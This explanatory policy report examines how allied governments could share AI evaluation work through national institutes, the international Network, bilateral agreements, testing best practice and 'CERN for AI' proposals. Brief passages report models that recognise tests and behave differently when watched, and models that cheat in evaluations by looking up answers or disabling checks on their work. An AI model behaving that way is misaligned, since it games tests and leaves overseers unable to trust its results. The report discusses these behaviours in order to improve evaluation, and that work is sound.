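# How allied states can build shared AI evaluation and safety bodies

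## What a shared AI evaluation body would do

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold. Developers test their own systems, and some hire outside firms to check the work. Since November 2023, a growing number of governments have also set up offices to test AI systems. "National institute" is the general term for such an office, whether its title includes "safety", "security" or "standards". The institutes focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but people use them nearly everywhere. Most governments therefore face systems they did not build and may have no right to inspect before release.

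A shared evaluation body would let several states do some of this testing together. It could range from a regular meeting of government scientists to a treaty organisation with its own laboratory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which has ten members, is an existing example of the lighter form. The testing capacity its members contribute is new and mostly small. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), governments have largely not built review systems for AI like those they have for new drugs or cars.

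### What an evaluation involves

A chemistry test from October 2026 gives a fair idea of the work. Scale AI, an American company, built it with the US national institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, which experts chose and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that either a legitimate chemist or someone trying to make a weapon might ask them.

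Scale put the questions to roughly 30 frontier models to test both capability and safeguards. On capability, Scale reports that the models got about half of the questions right and the best reached about 67%. On safeguards, models often identified a question as possibly dual-use and then answered it anyway. Scale's team had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

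Scale wanted to estimate "uplift", the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. A set of questions measures uplift only indirectly, since no novice tries to use the answers in a laboratory. Evaluators have not settled on a good way to measure it. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (24 November 2026), NIST asked for public comment on a CAISSI draft about how to measure uplift.

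To run such a test, an evaluator needs access to the model. Anyone can test a released model as a paying customer or download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters. But to learn of a danger before the public is exposed to it, a government needs pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model before its release. It may also want a version without the usual safeguards, because when a model refuses to answer, the tester can't tell what it could have said. In May 2026, when the US institute CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, renamed CAISSI in October 2026) announced new agreements with three companies, it disclosed that developers frequently supply it with such versions.

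Computing power matters more for testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, than for running 600 chemistry questions. A single attempt can take hours, and the evaluator needs many attempts to get a stable result.

A shared body would also have to keep its test material secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they score well on familiar questions without being any better at the subject. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the Canadian institute's case for being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber datasets. Sharing test material between states makes secrecy harder in practice, because the questions could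 leak from each additional state that holds them.

Skilled staff are harder to find than test questions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave an example in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026. If an agent has to book a flight, a check of the final result may show that the booking is correct but miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way, so somebody has to review every step. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, also reports that some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour in response. A tester who does not allow for this may be measuring good behaviour that the model shows only in tests.

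Finally, the evaluator needs the right to publish. If an institute finds a flaw and can tell only the developer, the developer may fix it, but other governments learn nothing. This right is less secure than it looks. The Associated Press reported that in August 2026 Congress began asking why the US institute had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. The institute has still published advice on how to test, including the November draft on uplift, but that advice is not a substitute for test results.

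### Seven functions that states could share

States could share seven functions: exchanging information, agreeing on methods, running tests together, recognising each other's results, pooling staff and computing power, setting standards, and acting on results. These are listed roughly from shallowest to deepest, where depth means how much an agreement changes what states would otherwise do. The order is not strict, because two governments could buy a computing cluster together long before either would rely on the other's evaluation of a model.

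Exchanging information is the least demanding task, because each state decides what to share. This already happens in the Network's meetings and, more widely, through the International AI Safety Report, whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report brings together published science but does not give readers access to any government's confidential test results.

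A shared body can go a little further by agreeing on test methods. Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores because one gave it more attempts or better instructions, or marked the answers more generously. A shared method fixes those choices in advance. The Network's members set out points of agreement in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* in February 2026 and completed a first best-practice document in July. Participants in the talks behind the February text could not agree on some quite basic points, such as how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be.

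In a joint testing exercise, several national institutes test the same models with a shared method and compare results. Members of the Network held one on AI agents in July 2025, covering leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

Under mutual recognition, members agree to accept one another's tests without repeating them. If Japan and Britain had such an agreement for cyber tests, a developer could give its model to the British institute once, and Japanese officials would rely on the result. No national institutes have publicly committed to this for frontier models. Each institute would have to trust the other's competence and candour, because its own staff might never have worked with the model. The institutes would first need comparable methods, which the Network's guidance has only begun to provide.

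Some pooling of staff and computing power already exists, but for research rather than evaluation. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund, supports research on how to keep AI systems safe and controllable. At its launch, the UK government offered researchers grants of up to £1 million each and up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits from Amazon's AWS. According to AISI, new partners had joined by February 2026 and the total had reached £27 million across 60 projects. Contributing to a grant fund is much easier than sharing an evaluation team because no partner has to show another an unreleased model.

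Setting standards is a separate task from agreeing on methods. A method specifies how testers measure a model, while a standard specifies what result is good enough, or what the developer must do if the result is bad. The Network has issued guidance for testers but has not set a pass mark for models. National governments are only slightly further along. In the US, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mandate to help industry develop voluntary standards. The same page also commits the centre to ensuring American dominance of international standards, an aim the other nine members of the Network are unlikely to share.

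The most far-reaching function is acting on a result by delaying a release, restricting who may use a model, or ordering a fix. Developers sometimes take such steps voluntarily. In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report. A single state has also acted. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told OpenAI not to release its GPT-5.6 model to the public yet, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Shakeel Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this a de facto licensing regime and complained that it was not based on a defined standard. Two White House offices reportedly made the decision, which illustrates that testing a model and deciding what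 happens to it can be separate roles.

The European Union's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models on the European market and demand corrective measures for all 27 member states. No group of states outside the EU has given a shared body similar powers. The EU is an unusual case because it had a common legislature, courts and market before it created the office.

### The national institutes

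Any shared body would have to start from its members' existing institutes, which differ a good deal. The table covers the ten members of the Network. The budget column is incomplete, and a dash does not mean zero.

| Member | Institute | Parent body | Power over developers | Budget and staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | None; access by agreement | £66m a year and 100+ technical staff, per AISI |
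| United States | CAISSI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None; voluntary agreements | $10m a year, per Associated Press |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission (DG Connect) | Can demand documents, run evaluations, require measures; fines of up to 3% of global turnover | – |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None known | C$50m over five years |
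| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None known | A$29.9m over four years |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None known | – |
| Republic of Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None known | – |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | None known | – |
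| France | INESIA | National government | None known | – |
| Kenya | No details announced | – | – | – |

The EU's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act, while AISI and CAISI test only what developers agree to show them.

The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but its institute gets about one-eighth of what Britain spends on AISI, according to the Associated Press. The gap is likely to widen. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI in October 2026. Budget is an imperfect guide to influence, though. The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that only the developer and the government had seen.

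The two institutes also have different jobs. AISI says its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of advanced AI. CAISI assesses security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but its mandate, according to NIST, also includes judging the state of international competition and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its place in the US government is also unsettled. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned a few months into the job. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that, in October 2026, the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House.

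### How the Network arose

The national institutes and the Network both go back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration calling for international cooperation on the risks of AI. The summit led to two national testing bodies, but the declaration set up no shared one. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, founded in April 2023 with £100 million, into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States created an institute of the same name inside NIST. Japan followed in February 2024. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to collaborate on at least one joint safety test.

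At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group agreed to link such institutes in a network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya, the only African member, had not been part of the Seoul group. Germany and Italy had been, but they did not take seats of their own, although the EU's membership covers them. The same ten were still members in July 2026. China and India are not members, although The Star reports that they have also formed institutes.

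Over the following year, the British and American governments, which had started the work, both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June the Trump administration renamed the American one and rewrote its mission around innovation and national security. The Network then changed its name too. Its members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed the present title, which mentions measurement, evaluation and science but not safety. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new name was probably also one the US government could accept, though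 no member has publicly given that as the reason.

At the same meeting, the United Kingdom became the Network Coordinator. The UK government described the role as "helping shape" rigorous approaches to measurement, and AISI said the task for 2026 was to turn what members had learned into more detailed best-practice documents. Neither description gives the coordinator power to direct another member's institute or require it to share results.

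### Four designs

Proposals for going further fall into four designs. Under the step-by-step approach, national institutes start with shared methods, exchanges and joint tests, and add commitments as trust grows. In a joint project, several states fund, own and govern a facility or programme together. A standing body is a permanent international organisation with a mandate, a secretariat and member states. In the fourth design, each state runs its own tests, answers to its own public for them, and chooses when and how far to cooperate with others.

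## The case for cooperating step by step

So far governments have mostly followed the step-by-step approach. Britain has made separate agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia, and the Network has issued two sets of guidance on how to test models. These texts are modest, which supporters of the approach see as a strength.

### Why start small

Their main argument is that evaluation science is too young to write into an institution's rules. AISI, writing for the Network in February 2026, called it a "fast-moving field" and listed five questions that members and companies had left open. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, become less useful over time. The Network now warns evaluators about "saturated" ones, on which the best models all score so highly that the results no longer distinguish them. If a treaty signed in 2024 had named an official benchmark, replacing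 it might require every member's consent, whereas a national institute can switch to a better one on its own.

This is a strong argument against writing methods into a treaty, but a weaker one against founding an institution, which can revise its own methods. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, began with safeguards for research reactors and small power reactors and expanded them later. A gradualist could answer that nuclear inspectors already knew how to weigh uranium, while AI evaluators still disagree about what some of their tests measure.

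The second argument is that working together step by step builds trust between technical staff. Officials can't sensibly rely on a foreign test result until they know how the other institute works, and they learn that by running tests with its staff and reading its records. Institutes would also like to exchange some sensitive information, such as Belfield's example of the date on which a company plans to start training its next model. Early notice would help a partner prepare its tests, but if the date leaked, the company might stop cooperating with the institute that shared it. A government will probably share such a date more readily with colleagues it has worked with for two years than with delegates to a new organisation.

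Small agreements are also quick. A treaty usually needs ratification, but the US Department of Commerce announced that the British-American partnership of April 2024 would "take effect immediately". The two governments had announced their institutes five months earlier. Governments also do not have to agree on regulation first. In November 2026, after a remote meeting on AI security convened by President Macron of France, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges between countries on risk assessment. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), she added that states could oversee models in different ways.

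Finally, a loose arrangement can continue after losing a member. If the United States left the Network, Britain's agreements with Canada and Australia would still stand, as would a memorandum between Australia and Canada, which the Australian Government plans to carry out through the two countries' institutes. British ministers have been looking for more such partners. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada, and said that AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had attracted interest from other countries.

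No member has left, so nobody has tested this last argument. If one did, the remaining institutes would keep their staff and methods, but they might lose touch with the government closest to most frontier developers.

### What the bilateral agreements promise

Most of these agreements are memorandums of understanding, which are written statements of intent that normally have no legal force. The table compares Britain's agreements by subject. A dash means the published text or summary has no specific clause on that subject.

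| Subject | UK–US, April 2024 | UK–Canada, May 2024 | UK–Australia, May 2026 | UK–Canada, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Shared approach to evaluation; at least one joint test, on a public model | "Pathways" for sharing expertise | Share best practice | Explore coordinated evaluations |
| Information | Share across all activities, within laws and contracts | Regular exchanges about standards | Share information on capabilities and risks | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods; Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
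| Staff | Explore exchanges | Set up measures for exchanges and secondments | Open to exchanges | Explore exchanges |
| Computing power | – | Share resources, including some British priority access | – | – |
| Research | Joint technical research | Identify joint priorities; work with the US on protecting social systems | Joint research on measuring and managing risks | – |
| Standards | Work with other governments on testing standards | Develop international safety standards | Support the Network's work | Develop interoperable standards; choose priorities for common ones |

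The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum with the United States, usually in terms of what the two governments "intend" to do. The only promise an outsider could check is the joint test, which needed no special access because the governments specified a publicly accessible model.

The information clause is broad, but it has an important exception for contracts. An institute that receives an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer may have promised to keep the results confidential. The memorandum leaves that promise in place, so the partner institute learns the results only if the developer's terms allow it. The summary also contains no deadline, budget or procedure for settling disagreements.

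Both governments committed to seeking similar partnerships elsewhere, and Britain announced one with Canada seven weeks later. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) contains the firmest promise in any of these texts, that the British institute "will share" with its Canadian counterpart its priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national computing facility. The promise covers only joint research and doesn't specify how much computing time Canada will get. Most other details were left for later because Canada had said little about its institute and the two governments were still working toward a memorandum.

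Cooperation on computing continued separately. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from Britain's AI minister, mentions a 2024 memorandum on computing power. In December 2025 the two countries built on it with a partnership involving Britain's National Supercomputing Centre.

Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026, after both had changed prime ministers. This is some evidence that institutes can keep working together through political turnover. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of action.

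The two governments will collaborate on interoperable standards so that good security practices can be recognized in both countries. They will also look for areas where common international standards are worth pursuing. These commitments do not include recognizing each other's tests.

The second area, information-sharing, contains the clearest advance on 2024. Sensitive reports can now go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so the institutes don't have to build a secure system from scratch. But this route doesn't help Japan, France or the other Network members outside the alliance. Information-sharing also covers lessons on making each society more resilient to AI risks.

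The third area, technical cooperation, includes regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them, but the governments will only explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The wording on staff is weaker than in 2024, when the two governments said they would "put measures in place" for exchanges and secondments. This may be an accident of drafting, but someone who believes in gradual trust-building would hope to see a number of completed secondments after nearly two and a half years.

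The agreement with Australia commits the two countries to less. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: sharing information and expertise, conducting joint research and supporting the Network. Australia was still setting up its institute when ministers signed the agreement, and expected it to help Australia build its own technical capability. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the institutes will track how AI could help both cyberattackers and defenders. Neither government's account includes a commitment to run a joint test.

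### What the Network has agreed about testing

The bilateral texts mostly leave open what a good evaluation looks like. The Network's members took up that question at their San Diego meeting, and the February 2026 text lists eight points of agreement:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they design or run it.
- They should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
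- They should fit the test conditions to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- They should report each evaluation separately and describe how they tried to draw out the model's abilities.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
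- They should give estimates of uncertainty and make test conditions realistic.
- They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work better in some than in others.

Most of this would be familiar from a research methods course. The point about languages is more specific to AI, and a group of countries has an advantage over a single institute there.

Members and companies had not settled whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. They also left open what to test first when resources are limited, how much to disclose, how flexible reporting templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model.

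By the Network's July meeting in Seoul, three institutes had each published an answer to one question. According to AISI's summary, Singapore's institute recommended testing whole systems in realistic environments and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. France's institute advised evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then to run light tests before expensive ones. Canada's institute addressed disclosure. Each answer gives one member's view, and none covers risk models or reporting templates.

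The common text from the Seoul meeting is more detailed. *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a manual for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It is written for evaluators using existing tests rather than writing new ones.

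The evaluator first writes down why it is running the test and exactly what the test should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The definition should also state what the test leaves out. The evaluator then has to give reasons to believe that the chosen tasks measure that ability (construct validity).

To choose a test, the evaluator next surveys public benchmarks. The evaluator should read individual questions where possible and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish between models. The questions may also be contaminated, meaning that a model has already seen them in training. The evaluator must also decide whether automatic grading suits the purpose, since it tempts people to measure whatever a machine can easily score. An evaluator who uses it should compare a sample of the grades with human judgements.

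Evaluators should score every model the same way. Giving every model the same instructions makes a comparison tidy, but wording that suits one model may make another look less able than it is. The Network therefore bases the choice of instructions on the evaluation's purpose. An evaluator comparing how a particular prompt affects different models should keep it constant, while one looking for the most a model can do should adapt it to that model.

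Evaluators use "elicitation" to draw out a model's abilities. They try different instructions and settings, such as how long the model reasons before answering, and record every change. The main danger is tuning the test to the same questions that will produce the final score. To avoid this, the Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for early experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result.

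That split makes the final result less precise. If an evaluator reserves 50 of a benchmark's 200 questions for the final result, the score of a model that gets half of those 50 right has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With all 200 questions, it would be about 7 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more, so evaluators can depart from them, but a legally binding version would need more care.

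The evaluator should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, which company's servers ran it, and how many attempts it had at each question. A model that succeeds once in five tries at every question scores 100% if one success counts as a pass, but 20% if the score is the average.

**Writing the code and running the test.** The evaluator should number each version of the test and start with small runs to catch errors before paying for a full one. The Network suggests shared software such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot. It also tells evaluators to keep complete logs and record the exact model version and settings, because an average score isn't enough to reproduce a result.

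To look for faults, the evaluator reads transcripts, especially of failed or strange runs. Some models cheat, for example by searching for the answers online or disabling a check that their work failed. Others mention that they seem to be in a test, which the evaluator should report. A model may also notice this without mentioning it, and the Network has no settled way to measure that. The evaluator also compares early results with scores published by the developer or others. A large gap may mean that the evaluator has a degraded copy of the model.

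This is useful advice, particularly for a new institute, but the Network left out tests of safeguards, AI agents, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and the help that a model gives to a human user. It also left out how to interpret results. Twenty months after the Network's founding, its members had agreed on a method for the sort of test that a new evaluator would probably run first. Supporters of the step-by-step approach can fairly say that this proves their point that the science is immature. But governments still have no detailed common method for several of the tests that bear most directly on dangerous uses. AISI says that agents will get particular attention in the next round.

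### Belfield's route from tests to inspections

States can go beyond shared guidance. In September 2024, Belfield described five phases that lead from national tests to an international agency with inspectors.

In the first step, national institutes evaluate a new generation of frontier models and share the results, at least confidentially. In the second, the Network develops secure ways to exchange data and its members begin to specialise. One institute might concentrate on biological risks while another studies the internal workings of models, so that no institute has to spread a small budget over everything. Belfield argues that if the members agree on the procedure for a particular test and then put it into their domestic rules, they have created a standard.

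In phase three, ministers at the AI summits would settle matters that technical staff cannot. They would agree on the level of risk at which a developer must act and what it must then do. Belfield also wants a permanent secretariat to follow up on promises between summits, since each host government has had to provide its own.

The fourth phase is to check compliance, starting with simple matters such as whether a company has published the safety policy it promised and whether its security matches that policy. Later, inspectors could use cryptographic methods to monitor large computing clusters remotely without learning what the companies are computing. In the fifth phase, they would visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring.

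Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades. By his count, the IAEA did not have a model agreement on inspections until thirteen years after its founding, in the early 1970s. He also expects industry to resist, as American drug companies did in the 1990s when they lobbied against verification of the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

The Network's July guidance belongs to the second phase. To complete that phase, each member's government would have to adopt the guidance into its domestic rules. Belfield's plan begins with voluntary cooperation among scientists, but it would end with participating states selling large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that comply with the agency's safeguards. The plan assumes that frontier training will continue to require enormous, visible data centres that only a few companies can afford.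 He accepts that it loses much of its appeal if developers find ways to train without them.

### The objection that none of this is binding

A government can abandon a memorandum without penalty, and an evaluator can ignore the Network's advice, so critics can reasonably ask why either should change anyone's behaviour.

Technical standards often spread because they save effort. Belfield points out that developers don't want to give a dozen governments the same information in different formats, or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. Institutes have a similar motive. One that adopts Inspect gets working software for running tests and logging results, and other Inspect users can check its records more easily.

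The July document is a small example of step-by-step cooperation. The Network based it on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated testing that has no legal force in the other members' territory. NIST published the draft in 2026, and by July all ten members had put their names to the resulting guidance.

Voluntary guidance can also help regulators apply existing rules. The Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code dates from July 2025, a year before the Network's guidance, so these requirements did not come from that guidance. But a regulator could use the guidance to decide whether a company's test was externally valid, meaning that its results hold outside the test. This use is limited for now because the EU's AI Office is the only one of the members' offices known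 to have legal powers over developers.

The reply is convincing for methods, which cost little to adopt and benefit whoever uses them. It is much less convincing where compliance is expensive. A developer saves time by preparing for one test format, but that convenience won't make it want to delay a model when it may lose money by doing so. Even two willing institutes could follow the July guidance exactly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

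## The case for a large joint project

Supporters of a joint project doubt that ten small offices can keep up with frontier developers, however well the offices cooperate. They want states to put money, computers and staff into one shared facility, which many call a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Chatham House, a British think tank, has asked whether the CERN model could work for AI. It notes that European governments founded CERN in 1954 to pool expertise and resources on a scale no single country could manage alone.

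### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

Physicists at CERN share particle accelerators. It is less obvious what states would share at a CERN for AI. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. The comments under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, include a summary of the catalogue, drafted with the AI model Claude. According to this summary, people use the label for:

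- an international safety institute that tests models
- a way to make Europe competitive in computing power
- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs
- a joint project to build frontier models.

Only the safety institute is mainly about evaluation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a closely related body, the "AI Safety Project", which would bring leading experts together to work out how to make advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse. It also describes a separate institution, the "Frontier AI Collaborative", meant to spread access to advanced AI.

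The most general joint computing project in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a facility that any large AI research project could use. Another version would reserve the machines for public goods such as clean energy and medical research.

Public AI (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI" as a counterweight, a multilateral lab "for the rest of the world" that would show countries can build AI together as a public good. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes the most ambitious form of joint development, in which frontier training runs would move into one international facility paired with a monitoring agency.

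These categories overlap, and some proposals don't say which they belong to. In a 2023 course project, *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, Wright complained that it was unclear whether the goal was to promote safety or capabilities. The ambiguity may help a proposal win support, but a government that joined to get a testing laboratory might later end up paying for a new AI company.

### Why supporters want scale

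The most obvious reason for a joint project is cost. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, concluded that competing in general-purpose models would cost more than any single European government or company could afford. According to the report, the EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 specialised AI chips in total, most of them from an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

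They also want enough computing power to try several approaches at once. Nobody knows how to make advanced AI trustworthy, and they think private companies mostly copy one another's strategies. A public project could run three to ten research programmes in parallel and accept that some will fail. The Centre for Future Generations has since argued that the AI industry spends only about 2% of its research budget on safety, which would leave a public project plenty of neglected work.

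A large public laboratory with a well-known mission might also keep more AI researchers in Europe. Researchers have left universities for companies largely because they want to test ideas at a scale that universities can't afford, according to Juijn and colleagues. They report that 71% of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, while more than 13% leave for the United States. These figures don't show that access to more chips would bring researchers back. Companies also offer top researchers millions of dollars in equity, which a public body would struggle to match.

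The argument most relevant to a shared evaluation body is that people who build frontier models will be better at testing them. An outside evaluator usually sees only the finished model. The team that trained it also has the training data, intermediate versions and records of failed runs, so it can look for when a dangerous skill appeared. It could also train a model to have a hidden flaw, then check whether its tests find it. Juijn and colleagues think a large joint project would be a good fit for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the patterns inside a model that produce its behaviour. Progress in that field seems to require a lot of computing power.

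This argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that the project must train frontier models. Researchers can plant flaws in small models and study the internals of any model whose parameters they have. The case for frontier training depends on how quickly knowledge from older or smaller models stops being useful, which supporters have not shown.

Finally, a joint project would be harder to abandon than a memorandum. The Centre for Future Generations wants long-term funding commitments like those at CERN, whose members, it says, promise to pay for at least seven years. A state that has helped pay for a data centre also has something to lose by leaving.

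The equipment itself, though, would do little to keep members committed. AI chips last about four years on average, so members would face a large new bill soon after the first three-year budget ended. Juijn and colleagues also tell governments that, if the research fails, the project can recover most of its infrastructure investment by renting its clusters to companies and academics. That makes joining less risky, but it also makes the project easier to close. The project would therefore have to rely mainly on its funding agreement to keep members in.

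### The Centre for Future Generations plan

The Centre's plan is the most detailed of these proposals. It builds on European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's suggestion of a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The 2024 report estimated the project's size and cost, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design for the institution.

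**Purpose.** The project would develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up useful applications. It would work in four areas: basic research on reliability and interpretability, scaling up promising methods into large models, applications such as cybersecurity, and hardware. At least a quarter of spending on computing and staff would go to basic research, because leaders might otherwise favour quick commercial results. The project would assess the safety of its own models, but the four areas don't include testing other developers' models, so governments would still need another way to learn about an unreleased American model.

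Programme directors would fund open research by teams at universities and companies across Europe, much as DARPA, the US defence research agency, does. Sensitive work, including research that could help cyberattackers, would almost always stay with in-house teams at a secure site. Each programme would last five to seven years, after a three-month trial in which its director had to defend the idea to experts.

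**Computing power and cost.** Juijn and colleagues estimated that the project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, to compete with leading companies by 2026. They would house them at no more than five campuses, because chips that work together on a large training run must exchange data very quickly. Spreading them across every member state would please more governments but waste much of the hardware's speed. The table gives their estimate for the first three years.

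| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superchips | €13bn | €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5bn | A percentage of the chip cost |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5bn | €14m per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5bn | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5bn | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1bn | Maintenance and administration |
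| Total | €31.5bn | |

The stated assumptions give about €0.9 billion for electricity rather than €1.5 billion, but the difference is small compared with the cost of the chips. The larger uncertainty is whether 200,000 superchips would still be competitive. Juijn and colleagues knew in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning much bigger facilities for later years, and that Google had already ordered at least 400,000 superchips. In early 2025 Microsoft's chief executive said his company would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. The European project's spending would average about €10.5 billion a year.

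The Centre expects most of the early money to come from the EU, national governments and private partners. The project could later earn more by licensing models and renting out spare computing power. When the 2024 report appeared, the Commission had announced €800 million over three years for new AI infrastructure, about a fortieth of what the plan requires.

A Member Representative Board of politically appointed delegates would control the project. Each state would nominate one delegate, who would need approval from a supermajority of the other states. The Commission might hold a tie-breaking seat, and votes could partly reflect how much each state had invested. The board would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions about scaling up or releasing models, but it would not manage the project day to day.

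Two boards of experts would report to it. The Mission Alignment Board would audit strategic decisions, publish parts of its findings, and plan how oversight should change as models become more capable. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on releases and check that staff followed the project's safety rules. Its members would work outside the executive director's authority, which should help them give unwelcome advice.

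However, the experts could not block a release. The politicians would decide, and their governments might share in the licensing revenue. Petropoulos and colleagues want political control because they think a supposedly neutral board would invite hidden influence. That is reasonable, but under their design the politicians would have to judge whether a model was safe enough to release while weighing how much their governments could gain from it.

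The founding members would be states in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more, vote, and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security research and products. Expansion could require a supermajority of both the full members and the founders, so that newcomers couldn't outvote the founders on admitting others. The board could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to technology or expel it for serious misconduct.

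The Centre cites Canada's €99.3 million contribution to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, as evidence that outside partners will pay. This evidence is limited, because the sum is about 0.3% of the joint project's three-year cost.

**Legal form.** The Centre asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare the legal forms of six existing institutions. It recommended a Joint Undertaking, which the EU uses for research partnerships with companies under Article 187 of one of its founding treaties. A Joint Undertaking can accept public and private money, pursue commercial work and set its own terms of employment. It can also admit non-EU states. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, has done so. The Centre rejected a new treaty organisation because it would take too long to set up.

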